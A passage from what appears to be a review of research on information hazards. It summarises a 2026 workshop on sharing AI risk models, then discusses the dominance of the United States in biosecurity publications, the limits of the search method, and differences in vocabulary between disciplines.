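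A more recent workshop produced *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). Participants favoured sharing general findings about AI risks widely but reserving detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. They thought the structure of a risk model was often more useful to share than its numbers, which may be more sensitive and less applicable elsewhere. They also suggested legal protection for those who disclose risks early, since people may otherwise have strong reasons to keep quiet. Workshops like this one add to the literature, but they are probably also a result of its growth, since organisers tend to choose subjects that already interest people.

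### Who is missing

The United States produced 570 of the 1,222 biosecurity records, or 47%. The United Kingdom came second with 66 and China third with 52. Only a few African countries, such as South Africa, Ethiopia and Kenya, contributed measurably. Mulakoli and colleagues, who work at Aga Khan University in Nairobi, argue that rich countries' priorities therefore shape the research and may crowd out work on threats that matter more elsewhere. They say African governments worry mainly about weak laboratories and poor disease surveillance. The disputes over publishing pathogen research, by contrast, have mostly involved well-equipped laboratories with dangerous results to report.

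The search method explains some of this imbalance. It covered only publications in English, so it missed papers in Chinese, Russian or French. It also left out government reports, and a count of papers reflects little of the practical work, such as that of a biosafety centre in Jordan that trains people to teach others. The Chinese and Japanese test sets show that the term "information hazards" has reached AI researchers in Asia, though mainly in its privacy sense.

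Disciplines are divided partly by vocabulary. Social scientists are well represented in the biosecurity records, but computer scientists are not. Philosophers often write about "forbidden knowledge" or "harmful research" rather than "information hazards", and a historian, lawyer or psychologist who studies secrecy may never use Bostrom's term. A better count would require searching for several terms in several languages, reading the results to separate the meanings, and reporting them as a share of each field's output.

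Even that count would leave out people who study hazards but cannot publish, such as officials with classified knowledge and company researchers bound by confidentiality agreements. It would also leave out those who choose not to publish, so MIRI's years of private research would add almost nothing to it.
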